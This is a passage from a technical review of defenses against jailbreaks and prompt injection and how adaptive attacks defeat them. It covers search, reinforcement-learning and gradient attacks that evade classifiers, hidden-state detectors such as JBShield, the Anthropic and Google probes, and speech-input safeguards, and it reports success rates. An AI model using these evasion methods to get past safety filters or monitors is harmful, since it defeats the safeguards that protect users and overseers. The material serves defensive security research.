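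- **People:** more than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but didn't know that a defense might be present.

The reinforcement-learning attacks on RPO and Circuit Breakers also used the probabilities of the target words, which many commercial services don't reveal. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to exploit its scoring rule instead of beating the defense.

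The table shows their results. The agent figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defense | What it does | Attacker | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | Search | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Search | 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimized suffix | Reinforcement learning; gradients | 98%; 96% |
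| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Reinforcement learning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filters with a classifier | Search | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters with a classifier | Search | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filters with Google's own detector | Search | 90% |
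| PIGuard | Filters with a classifier | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and compares its actions | Search | 89% |

Without a defense, the search succeeded against Gemini every time, while the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded only 30% of the time. Testing with the fixed attack alone would therefore have missed most of the danger.

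With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, giving the search details of the MELON defense raised the attack success rate from 76% to 95%. The search then found injections that took effect during the user's real task but not during MELON's rerun.

PIGuard partly resisted the attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The search succeeded against it 75% of the time with no defense, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting, which hardly affected ordinary tasks. Nasr and colleagues expected a larger attack budget to overcome this resistance too.

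The RPO result is harder to interpret because it doesn't include how often the same attacks work without the suffix. It shows that an attacker can beat RPO, but not how much the suffix lowers the attacks' success rate.

### Why people and language models do the adapting

In the image studies of 2017 and 2020, a person worked out what a defense depended on and wrote a suitable loss, then used gradient search to find the attack. Gradient search was too unreliable on text, so Nasr and colleagues mostly relied on attackers that write and revise whole sentences.

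People were the most successful. On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favors people because it compares up to several hundred of them with a single run of the search. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

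Automated attackers have since improved. *PISmith* (2026) describes one trained by reinforcement learning on 100 examples. Against a smaller version of MetaSecAlign, it succeeded 87% of the time on the first try, while three search methods averaged between 11% and 21%. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new algorithms for choosing attack tokens. The best one succeeded every time against the 70-billion-weight MetaSecAlign, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The unreliability of token-level attacks in 2025 may therefore have been temporary.

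Nasr and colleagues also point out that adversarial training on images has worked only when it generates new attacks during training. RPO does this too, but only every 50 rounds and for 25 requests, and it can change just 20 tokens instead of every weight in the model. These limits may leave it unable to protect against attacks that the search didn't generate.

The 12 defenses included none of the gradient or saliency detectors covered so far, so the study's results apply to GradSafe, Gradient Cuff and Token Highlighter only by analogy. The four filters are the closest comparison, because an attacker could use a gradient score to guide the search, as Nasr and colleagues did with the filters' confidence scores. But the filters were tested on prompt injections, many of which asked for ordinary actions such as sending an email. A detector built to recognize harmful requests might miss these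 even if the attacker didn't adapt to it, and might do better against a jailbreak that has to ask for something harmful.

### Whether raising the attacker's costs is enough

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, not how much effort that would take. In their view, a defense that a cluster of GPUs can overcome in a day is not secure in the way encryption is.

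Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have limited budgets, so a defender can succeed by making attacks cost more than they are worth. *TRACE* (2026) offers a simple measure of this:

cost per success = average effort per request / attack success rate

Suppose an attacker spends 20 queries per request on average and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success costs 25 queries. If a defense raises the effort to 60 queries and lowers the success rate to 30%, each success costs 200, eight times as much. (These numbers are invented.)

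By this standard, most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested still look weak. When the search succeeded against Gemini, it took a median of 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude failed attacks, so they understate how many queries an attacker would need, but a few dozen queries would deter almost no one.

A defense also has to increase the computation needed for the easiest attack that works. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed about 400 trillion operations per request, PAIR 39 trillion, and ready-made templates 23 trillion. GCG needed 20 times as much computation on this model as on the smallest model in the same family, while templates needed only 2.8 times as much. Protection against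 gradient attacks alone would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can use a template.

The attacker's budget still matters with current models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of prompt injections when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget. A service that can detect and block repeated attempts would be closer to 87%.

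Some designers now state the limits of their tests. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), which describes a defense that rewrites prompts, reports results only for fixed attacks and does not claim robustness against an attacker who knows the rewriting rule.

### Defenses that have done better since

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) accept in *SecPO* that MetaSecAlign failed. Their team includes two of MetaSecAlign's designers and Chawin Sitawarin, who built the search attack for Nasr and colleagues. They attribute the failure partly to MetaSecAlign's training. It used weak, fixed attacks and penalized the model for moving too far from the undefended model's response to the same injected text, even though that response is often the one the attacker wants.

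SecPO uses a safer reference. An ideal model would respond to a document with a planted instruction exactly as the undefended model responds to the clean document:

p_ideal(reply | injected document) = p_undefended(reply | clean document)

The developer can calculate the right-hand side during training because they planted the instruction themselves. Chen and colleagues combined this with adversarial training, in which a language model tries up to 240 times to find a strong injection for each example.

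Within 800 attempts per task, the search attack succeeded 8.8% of the time against the new model and 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. The most successful of three adaptive attacks reached 13.3%, compared with 94.0% before. Nine tests of ordinary ability showed no noticeable loss. This is much stronger evidence than Zhou and colleagues had for RPO, because the attacks had already beaten other defenses. But the designers again tested their own defense, the attacker had no access to the weights in the main tests, and the method covers only prompt injections in text the developer has marked as untrusted.

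Other defenses don't depend on the model resisting the attack. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With a filter written in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter suits a secret that the developer can specify in advance, but it would be much harder to write one that catches every harmful answer a chatbot could give.

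CaMeL and similar systems have the agent plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so an injection can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these out because their attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. They also noted that such systems can handle only some tasks, since an agent often has to read a document before it can decide what to do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using attackers who know the rules to test CaMeL and other controls on an agent's actions. It treats whether these defenses would withstand such attacks as an open question.

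## Detectors that read a model's hidden states

A model computes its hidden states, one vector for each prompt token at each layer, before it generates the first word of its reply. A detector can therefore read them without GradSafe's backward pass or Gradient Cuff's 110 model calls.

### Refusal directions, concepts and distances

Harmful and harmless prompts tend to produce different hidden states. Subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones gives a direction that researchers associate with refusal. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Arditi and colleagues found such a direction in 13 open chat models. Adding it to the hidden states made a model refuse harmless prompts, and removing it made the model answer harmful ones. Suffixes found by GCG weaken the signal along this direction.

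HiddenDetect, a 2025 detector, builds a refusal vector from words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "unable". It computes the cosine similarity between this vector and the hidden state of the prompt's last token at several layers, and flags the prompt if the combined similarity passes a threshold. A jailbreak works by weakening the refusal signal, so HiddenDetect can catch a successful one only if the remaining signal still passes the threshold despite being too weak to make the model refuse.

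JBShield uses two directions in the model's hidden states. The toxic direction runs from harmless requests to harmful ones, and the jailbreak direction runs from plain harmful requests to the same requests with a jailbreak added. JBShield flags a prompt only if it scores high on both. A plain harmful request should score high only on the toxic direction, and the model can refuse it without JBShield's help. To find the jailbreak direction, the defender needs about 30 examples of each kind of jailbreak.

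A detector can also do without attack examples and look for prompts that differ from harmless ones in any way. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here x is the prompt's hidden state, or a shorter list of measurements taken from it, and μ is the average of x over harmless prompts. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each entry of x varies among harmless prompts and which entries vary together.

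Suppose a detector takes two measurements. Among harmless prompts, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes

d = √[(x₁² − 1.6·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.36]

| | Measurements | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Prompt B | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

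The two prompts are equally far from the average, but B combines a high value with a low one, which harmless prompts rarely do. With these invented numbers, a threshold of 3 would flag B and pass A. Like a perplexity filter, this kind of detector may also flag unusual but harmless prompts.

### Adaptive attacks and alarming words

Zhang and colleagues tested hidden-state detectors, setting each threshold so that the detector flagged about 5% of ordinary instructions. They tested each detector against GCG attacks adapted to it, and separately measured false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about making a bomb-shaped cake.

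Besides HiddenDetect and their own detector, MTK, they tested two others. HSF is a small classifier that reads the last layer's hidden states for the final few tokens. SaP learns a safe region with flat boundaries in hidden-state space and flags any prompt outside it. The table's results for ordinary GCG and for alarming words come from Llama-2.

| Detector | Catches ordinary GCG | Catches adapted GCG, Llama-2 | Catches adapted GCG, Vicuna | Flags harmless prompts with alarming words |
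|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% | 6% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% | 32% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 85% | 2% |

The attack adapted to HiddenDetect still jailbroke Llama-2 81% of the time and Vicuna 90% of the time, so the attacker gave up little by evading the detector. HiddenDetect had looked strong on Vicuna before this test, with an AUROC of 0.95 against ordinary GCG. Its score changes smoothly with the prompt's hidden states, so an attacker with full access to the model can lower the score and the affirmation loss together.

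MTK, short for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics, compares a prompt with a fixed set of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples:

1. At each layer, rank all 1,600 examples by how close their hidden states are to the prompt's.
2. Find the ten closest harmless examples and average their ranks.
3. Put the averages for all layers in order, which gives one number per layer.
4. Flag the prompt if this sequence looks unusual to an anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts.

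If the ten nearest examples are all harmless, the average rank is 5.5, the lowest possible. In another invented example, a harmless prompt might have average ranks of 6, 7 and 6 at three layers, and a jailbreak 30, 140 and 12. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to resemble harmful requests at some layers and harmless ones at others, whereas harmless prompts stay near other harmless prompts throughout.

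The 85% in the table is for one attack on Vicuna. Zhang and colleagues also report an average of 85% on Llama-2 across 27 versions of the attack, made from three evasion losses with nine weights each. That average is less informative because it includes seven versions that jailbroke the model at most 5% of the time. MTK caught all of them, which raises the average but does little to protect the model. The most damaging version jailbroke the model 75% of the time and MTK caught 75% of its prompts, so about 19% of attempts would have both jailbroken the model and evaded MTK.

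All three evasion losses were based on distances between hidden states, while MTK uses ranks. The tests didn't include a search guided by MTK's score, the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues used against prompt-injection filters. MTK did much worse when Tehabsim and colleagues set its threshold using messages from real users.

Harmless prompts that contain alarming words mislead some detectors much more than others. HSF flagged 32% of these prompts and Gradient Cuff flagged 12%, which fits Zhang and colleagues' argument that existing detectors react to words and not to intent. The argument fits less well with HiddenDetect, whose false positive rate rose only from 5% to 6% on these prompts, and with SaP, whose rate fell from 4% to 3%.

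MTK also had an advantage on these prompts because a quarter of its harmless examples contained alarming words and came from OR-Bench, the benchmark that supplied the test prompts. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the other detectors similar examples in training. HiddenDetect then flagged 4% of the harmless prompts instead of 6%, and caught 80% of ordinary GCG attacks instead of 83%. SaP's false alarm rate fell to 1%, but it now caught only 41% of the attacks. SelfDefend uses a second language model to judge the prompt. Its false alarm rate fell from 55% to 26%, and it still caught 99% of the attacks.

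A threshold chosen for one model may not suit another. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) measured this with *SALLIE*, a detector for text and images. At each of several layers, it finds the prompt's nearest neighbors among labeled examples and calculates the share that are malicious, then averages the shares. When they moved it to Gemma-4-E2B, a small Google model they had not used to choose the detector's settings, resetting the threshold alone raised the F1 score from 0.62 to 0.79 for text and from 0.68 to 0.98 for images. New data can also shift the false positive rate. Azov and colleagues allowed at most 0.1% false positives when they calibrated their best version, but on new text the rate was 0.5%.

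### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

The JBShield paper reported that adaptive GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B never succeeded. It gave few details of the attack, and no code for it was released, so Derya and Sunar designed their own. Their attack weakened the model's refusal signal while keeping JBShield's toxic score below the threshold.

The attack left the jailbreak score high on every prompt, but JBShield still let them through because it flags a prompt only when both scores are high. Gradient-Controlled Decoding, which also requires two high scores, may have the same weakness.

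In the strongest of five main settings, 53.4% of the suffixes evaded the detector and produced a harmful answer. The search found a suffix for only 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47% of the requests. Weakening refusal alone worked at most 6.1% of the time, because JBShield still detected nearly all of those prompts.

Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind of prompt, but the attack still succeeded between 43.6% and 64.1% of the time. JBShield's second component changes the model's hidden states to restore refusal. With this component, the attack's success rate fell to 30.7% in the strongest setting.

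Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), measures each prompt's cosine similarity to the refusal direction for the last five tokens at three layers, which gives 15 numbers. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance from these numbers to a group of harmless prompts and to a group of plain harmful requests, and flags the prompt if both distances are large. RTV needs no jailbreak examples and, like JBShield, leaves plain harmful requests for the model to refuse.

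| Attack on Llama-3-8B | JBShield catches | RTV catches |
|---|---|---|
| Attack designed against JBShield | about 0% | 100% |
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN, template version | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Base64 | 97% | 100% |

The first row is weak evidence of how hard RTV is to evade, because that attack targeted a different detector. In the other rows, JBShield had an advantage because it had examples of each attack. PAIR's fluent prompts were the hardest for both detectors.

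Derya and Sunar then attacked RTV with full knowledge of its design and threshold. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed an average of 514 rounds, compared with 40 for the attack on JBShield. They attribute these results to a conflict between weakening refusal and making a prompt look harmless. But they define the refusal direction as running from harmless prompts to harmful ones, so weakening refusal should make a prompt look more harmless by this measure. The low success rate may have another cause, such as a weak search.

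The attack also tried only to make prompts resemble the harmless group, even though RTV passes prompts that resemble either group. The number of measurements is unlikely to explain the result. Derya and Sunar cite earlier work in which Bailey and colleagues evaded Mahalanobis detectors that used thousands of numbers from the hidden states. Those attackers could change the token vectors directly, which is easier than finding words with the same effect.

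### Whether evading the detector destroys the request

HiddenDetect and JBShield examine only the last token, which a suffix can strongly affect. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* looks for the refusal signal earlier in the prompt. It copied hidden states from a prompt such as "How to make a bomb?" into the model's processing of "How to make a cake?", one position at a time, and checked whether the model then refused. Copying worked best in the middle layers at the token just after the harmful word, and less well at the last token.

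In most language models, each token's hidden states depend only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change the hidden states of the request before it, even if it stops the model from refusing. SALO, a small neural network, is based on this idea. It scans the hidden states of every token in about ten middle layers and uses the strongest responses. It was trained on about 5,500 prompts, with the jailbreaks removed.

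SALO caught between 85% and 97% of GCG attacks on three models when its threshold was set to flag 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts, many of which sound harmful. A detector that measured refusal only at the last token caught almost none on the two models where it was tested. When SALO averaged over all positions instead of using the strongest response, its detection rate for the template version of AutoDAN fell from 100% to 0%, apparently because averaging diluted the signal from the few revealing tokens.

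SALO's designers also ran an adaptive GCG attack with full access to the detector.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | SALO catches | Jailbreaks the model | Does both: jailbreaks and evades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCG | 98.6% | 25.7% | 1.4% |
| Adapted to SALO | 84.3% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

SALO's designers found that the prompts that evaded it had often lost their harmful meaning. For example, a request about manipulating financial markets ended in a suffix that mentioned pylint, a programming tool, and the model gave a confused answer about pylint instead. The one attack that worked asked for a review of a product the writer had never used, a request the model might have answered anyway. The designers concluded that an attacker can't remove the refusal signal without also removing the harmful request.

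The test is too small to support such a strong conclusion. It used 70 prompts on one model and ran 50 rounds of search, a tenth as many as the RPO tests. Even the ordinary attack jailbroke the model only about a quarter of the time. The adapted attack also put five times as much weight on evasion as on the jailbreak, which favors innocent-looking text that does nothing harmful. The only smaller weight tested was zero, so the test can't show whether a more balanced attack would have kept the request intact.

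The argument about earlier tokens is stronger, but it applies only to text added after the request. An attacker who rewords the request or puts text before it can change those hidden states too. SALO also depends on the model recognizing harmful intent, so its designers warn that it may miss encoded requests that the model doesn't understand.

MTK, RTV and SALO all did fairly well under adaptive attacks, but each detector's own designers ran the attacks, and JBShield had also passed its designers' test.

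### A test with a very small budget

An adaptive test can also fail to threaten a detector because it lets the attacker change too little. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, attached a small detector to Mamba-130M, a language model with a different design from most chatbots. The detector reads only the vectors from the model's token table, without running the deeper layers, so it isn't strictly a hidden-state detector.

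In one test, an attacker with access to gradients made small changes to the token vectors of 20 harmful prompts, with the total change to each prompt limited to 0.5. To succeed, an attack had to push the detector's score below 0. After 100 steps, the average score had fallen from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still caught every prompt.

The attack lowered the score by only 0.006, but it needed a reduction about 600 times as large. This search couldn't evade the detector within this budget, but the test doesn't establish how the detector would respond to a changed word, because replacing one token with another can move its vector much further than the test allowed.

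Thapliyal also tested attacks that replace tokens, allowing each attacker only ten steps. On 30 direct harmful requests, an attacker who saw only the detector's score evaded it 93% of the time, and one who used gradients evaded it every time. The attack without gradients did far better than the first gradient attack. This is often a sign of obfuscated gradients, but the small budget is enough to explain it here. Neither attack worked on requests inside role-play templates. The tests measured only evasion, so they don't show whether a chatbot would still have answered the altered requests.

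A separate mathematical result in the same work does guarantee resistance to small changes. The classifier it covers updates its state xₜ from the previous state and the next token's vector uₜ:

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ

If the absolute values in every row of A add up to less than 1, the effect of a small change shrinks at each step and the total effect stays bounded. For example, if each step keeps 90% of the earlier error and adds at most 0.01, the error never exceeds 0.1. The guarantee applies to a small classifier of toxic comments, not to the jailbreak detector. The smallest change in the main comparison was smaller than the effect of a typical typo, and at that size the guarantee covered 59% of correctly classified comments.

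The jailbreak detector also flagged 55.7% of difficult harmless prompts, such as questions about security or chemistry. With a higher threshold, it flagged 1.0% of them and still caught 99% of the harmful prompts. A linear classifier on the average token vector did at least as well on every detection measure.

### Why a cheap outside filter can't catch everything

Hidden-state detectors have not solved the problem of adaptive attacks, but there is a theoretical reason to prefer them to filters that read only text. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can catch every harmful prompt.

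The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to create, but solving one takes a set amount of computation. One puzzle, proposed in 1996, requires repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by a very large number. Each squaring needs the previous result, so using more computers doesn't speed it up.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a request:

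1. Start with a program that writes many different harmless prompts by making random choices among words.
2. Replace the random choices with the digits of a puzzle whose solution is a harmful request.
3. Build a model that recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the request.

If the program chooses between two equally likely words at 200 places, its choices can carry 200 binary digits. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish those digits from random ones, so it can't block the prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

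The theorem shows only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way, and developers don't have to build chatbots that search their prompts for puzzles. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter with as much computing time as the model. Two other theorems cover more powerful filters, including any that run in polynomial time, but they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key.

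Checking the reply may be easier, because the filter has the model's output to examine. Ball and colleagues show that this can also fail when the harm in a reply is hard to judge, even if the filter has more time than the model. One of their examples is a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. A filter for plainly harmful instructions doesn't face this difficulty.

They conclude that safety requires access to the model's internal workings. A hidden-state detector has this access, so it can use the results of the model's computation. Once the model has solved the puzzle, its hidden states may contain the request in a form that a small detector can read. The theorem doesn't show that they do, and a model built to deceive could also hide the request there. Like Tramèr's reduction for image detectors, the theorem describes a limit but doesn't provide a working method.

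### Probes in use at Anthropic and Google

Two companies now use hidden-state detectors to protect commercial chatbots. Both use probes, small classifiers that read hidden states the chatbot has already computed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight and adds up the results:

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ turns the total into a probability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The paper estimates that a linear probe on all the layers of a model with 27 billion weights would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

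Anthropic's probe checks the conversation as the model writes its reply. This could help against attacks such as Crescendo, whose harmful material appears mostly in the replies. The training labels apply to whole conversations, so if two conversations begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% score for their shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight to the points where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token couldn't cause a flag.

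If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, scores the conversation. The system then combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The table compares this system with three that don't use a probe. The second column shows each system's compute as a percentage of what Anthropic's older system uses.

| System | Compute | Serious weaknesses found by testers | Refusals on real traffic |
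|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and reply together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it saves computation. The complete system used about one fortieth of the computation of the single classifier in the second row. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. That is much lower than the 0.38% reported for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, but slightly higher than the rates in the second and third rows.

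Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to find a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No one found a method that worked for all eight.

These testers could adapt their attacks, so the results are much stronger evidence than a test on old jailbreaks. The difference between the systems is less certain because the counts are small. One more discovery would have doubled the last system's rate and put it above the two before it. Not finding a universal jailbreak is also limited evidence. Testers in the same program found none for the system in the third row, but experts outside the program later did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

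Google's probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best probes were about as accurate as a classifier based on a full Gemini model, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. False alarms are a particular problem in cybersecurity because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones from programmers and people defending computer systems.

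Their main difficulty was long prompts. Suppose one token in a prompt of 1,000 scores 8 and the rest score 0. The average is 0.008, too low for any useful threshold to catch, but the highest score is still 8. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that uses the highest scores, for much the same reason as SALO's designers did. It did better on long prompts than probes that average the scores.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classified the clear cases, and only the uncertain ones went to the language model. When 8% of cases went to the language model, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the measurements had wide margins of error. They also report that such a combination can do better than the language model alone at about one fiftieth of its cost.

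Google has deployed probes that detect cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, and that jailbreaks and long conversations remain partly unsolved problems.

Both accounts date from January 2026, and both companies have since released stronger models. A probe is trained on the hidden states of one model, so each new model needs its own probe and new tests. Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore don't show how well a probe protects the models in use in late 2026.

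## ALMGuard and other defenses for speech input

Many chatbots now accept speech as well as text, and speech is easier to attack. A recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second. An attacker can change each number slightly, like the pixels in an image, instead of replacing whole tokens as they must with text.

An audio language model is a chatbot that takes recordings as input. An audio encoder turns the recording into vectors, which a language model receives along with the written part of the prompt. Many of these models use the encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. Whisper first converts the sound into a Mel spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong the sound is in each frequency band at each moment. The bands follow the Mel scale, which reflects how people judge pitch, so they are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones. In most of the tests below, the grid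 has 128 bands and 3,000 time steps for 30 seconds of sound.

An attacker with the model's weights can compute the gradient of the affirmation loss with respect to every number in the recording. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) used synthetic voices to read 246 harmful requests to two open models, Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. By their count, neither model complied with any request, even with random noise added. When they optimized the noise with a gradient attack, the success rate was 79.5% on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni.

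LLaMA-Omni may have been less safe to begin with than this test suggests. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparse Tokens Suffice* that it gave harmful answers to 49% of spoken requests with no attack, though they used different requests and a different judge.

### Detectors for speech recognition

Researchers first studied these attacks on speech recognizers, where the attacker tries to get a recording transcribed as some other phrase, such as a command to a voice assistant. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that hid commands in music and played them through a loudspeaker. It worked for 98% of the chosen commands on popular voice assistants, although volume, distance and loudspeaker brand affected it.

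Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, first tried defenses developed for images. They rounded the sound values, smoothed them, lowered the sampling rate, or passed the recording through a network trained to reconstruct ordinary speech. These methods lowered the success rate of an attack on single-word commands from 84% to between 2% and 8%, but an attack designed to account for them still succeeded.

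They then proposed a detector that uses the order of words in time:

1. Transcribe only the first part of the recording, for example the first half.
2. Transcribe the whole recording and keep the corresponding first part of the transcript.
3. Flag the recording if the two texts differ too much.

In an invented example, someone says "please call my sister tomorrow morning". The recognizer transcribes the first half of the recording alone as "please call my", which matches the start of the full transcript. An attacker then alters the recording so that the full transcript becomes "open the front door right now". The recognizer might now transcribe the first half alone as "please fall by", which doesn't match "open the front". The detector works if the attacker's changes have the intended effect only when the recognizer has the whole recording.

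The detector had an AUROC of 0.930 on one speech dataset and 0.936 on another, and it caught every tested command hidden in a song. Yang and colleagues also reported that an attacker who knew every detail of the detector could not evade it.

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the detector's hardest version, which chooses at random how much of the recording to transcribe separately, and got past it every time. They added consistency over time to the attack's loss as another condition. According to Hussain and colleagues, the loss covered several of these lengths, so the altered recording produced a consistent transcript whichever length the detector chose. The original adaptive test had therefore been incomplete.

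WaveGuard also compares two transcripts, but it changes the sound instead of cutting it short. It transcribes the recording x and a transformed copy g(x), then flags the recording if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold. The measure is the character error rate:

CER(a, b) = (edits needed to turn a into b) / (length of the longer text)

For example, turning "open the door" into "often the door" takes two edits, and the longer text has 14 characters, so the rate is 2/14, or about 0.14. Like the odds test for images, WaveGuard relies on adversarial examples being less stable than ordinary inputs.

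Hussain and colleagues tested several transformations against an attacker who knew the defense fully. Converting the sound to a Mel spectrogram and back held up better than simple compression and filtering, as did linear predictive coding, which describes each short stretch of speech with a few numbers and rebuilds the sound from them. Both methods discard detail that people hardly notice. Hussain and colleagues argued that speech recognizers might be harder to attack than image classifiers because they combine several stages, and an attacker's changes have to survive all of them.

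This is possible, but the evidence comes from the designers' own attack, and Yang and colleagues' detector had also passed its designers' test. The search may have failed because rebuilding a sound from a compact description can make gradients less useful, rather than because the detector is robust.

### SPIRIT: replacing the neurons that noise affects most

Djanibekov and colleagues designed a defense for audio language models that repairs the model's internal values. They suspected that adversarial noise works through a small number of sensitive neurons. To find them, they compared each neuron's output on a clean recording with its output on the attacked version:

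Δᵢ = average over the recording of |output of neuron i with noise − output without noise|

They ranked the neurons by Δ, selected between 0.1% and 20% of them, and tried three ways of changing their outputs. Patching replaces each selected output with its value on a clean recording. Bias addition adds 1 to it, and pruning sets it to 0. If a neuron outputs 0.4 on the clean recording and 2.0 on the attacked one, patching restores 0.4, bias addition gives 3.0, and pruning gives 0. (The outputs are invented.)

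They tried each method in the audio encoder and in the language model. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio. Answer quality is GPT-4's score, from 1 to 10, for answers to ordinary questions about audio. The last column is the share of words transcribed wrongly in clear audiobook recordings.

| Defense | Attacks stopped | Answer quality | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
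| Random noise, weakest setting | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% |
| Noise reduction only | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Patching 10% of encoder neurons | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Patching 5% of language-model neurons | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching 20% of language-model neurons | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| Pruning 20% of language-model neurons | 90.4% | 5.64 | – |
| Bias addition to 0.1% of encoder neurons | 99.7% | 5.97 | 85.93% |

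Ordinary noise reduction stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, so the main benefit of patching is better answers. The first column can be misleading. In the last row, adding 1 to one encoder neuron in a thousand stopped almost every attack, but the model then got most words wrong when transcribing speech. The scoring rule searched replies for set phrases, so it could count a meaningless reply as safe. One reply that Djanibekov and colleagues list as a successful defense repeats a few words about taxes over and over.

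The patching results also combine two setups. To measure how many attacks patching stopped, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement values from the original, pre-attack recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. For answer quality and transcription, they used a version cleaned by noise reduction, as a defender would have to. They didn't measure how many attacks patching stops in that setup. The method also takes three times as much computation as running the model normally, plus the noise reduction.

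The attacker had full access to the model but prepared every attack without the defense in place. Djanibekov and colleagues argued that a defense that withstands such a strong attacker should also withstand weaker ones. But an attacker who knows about the noise reduction could include it in the search for an attack, and a test of ALMGuard suggests this would work.

### How ALMGuard chooses its frequency bands

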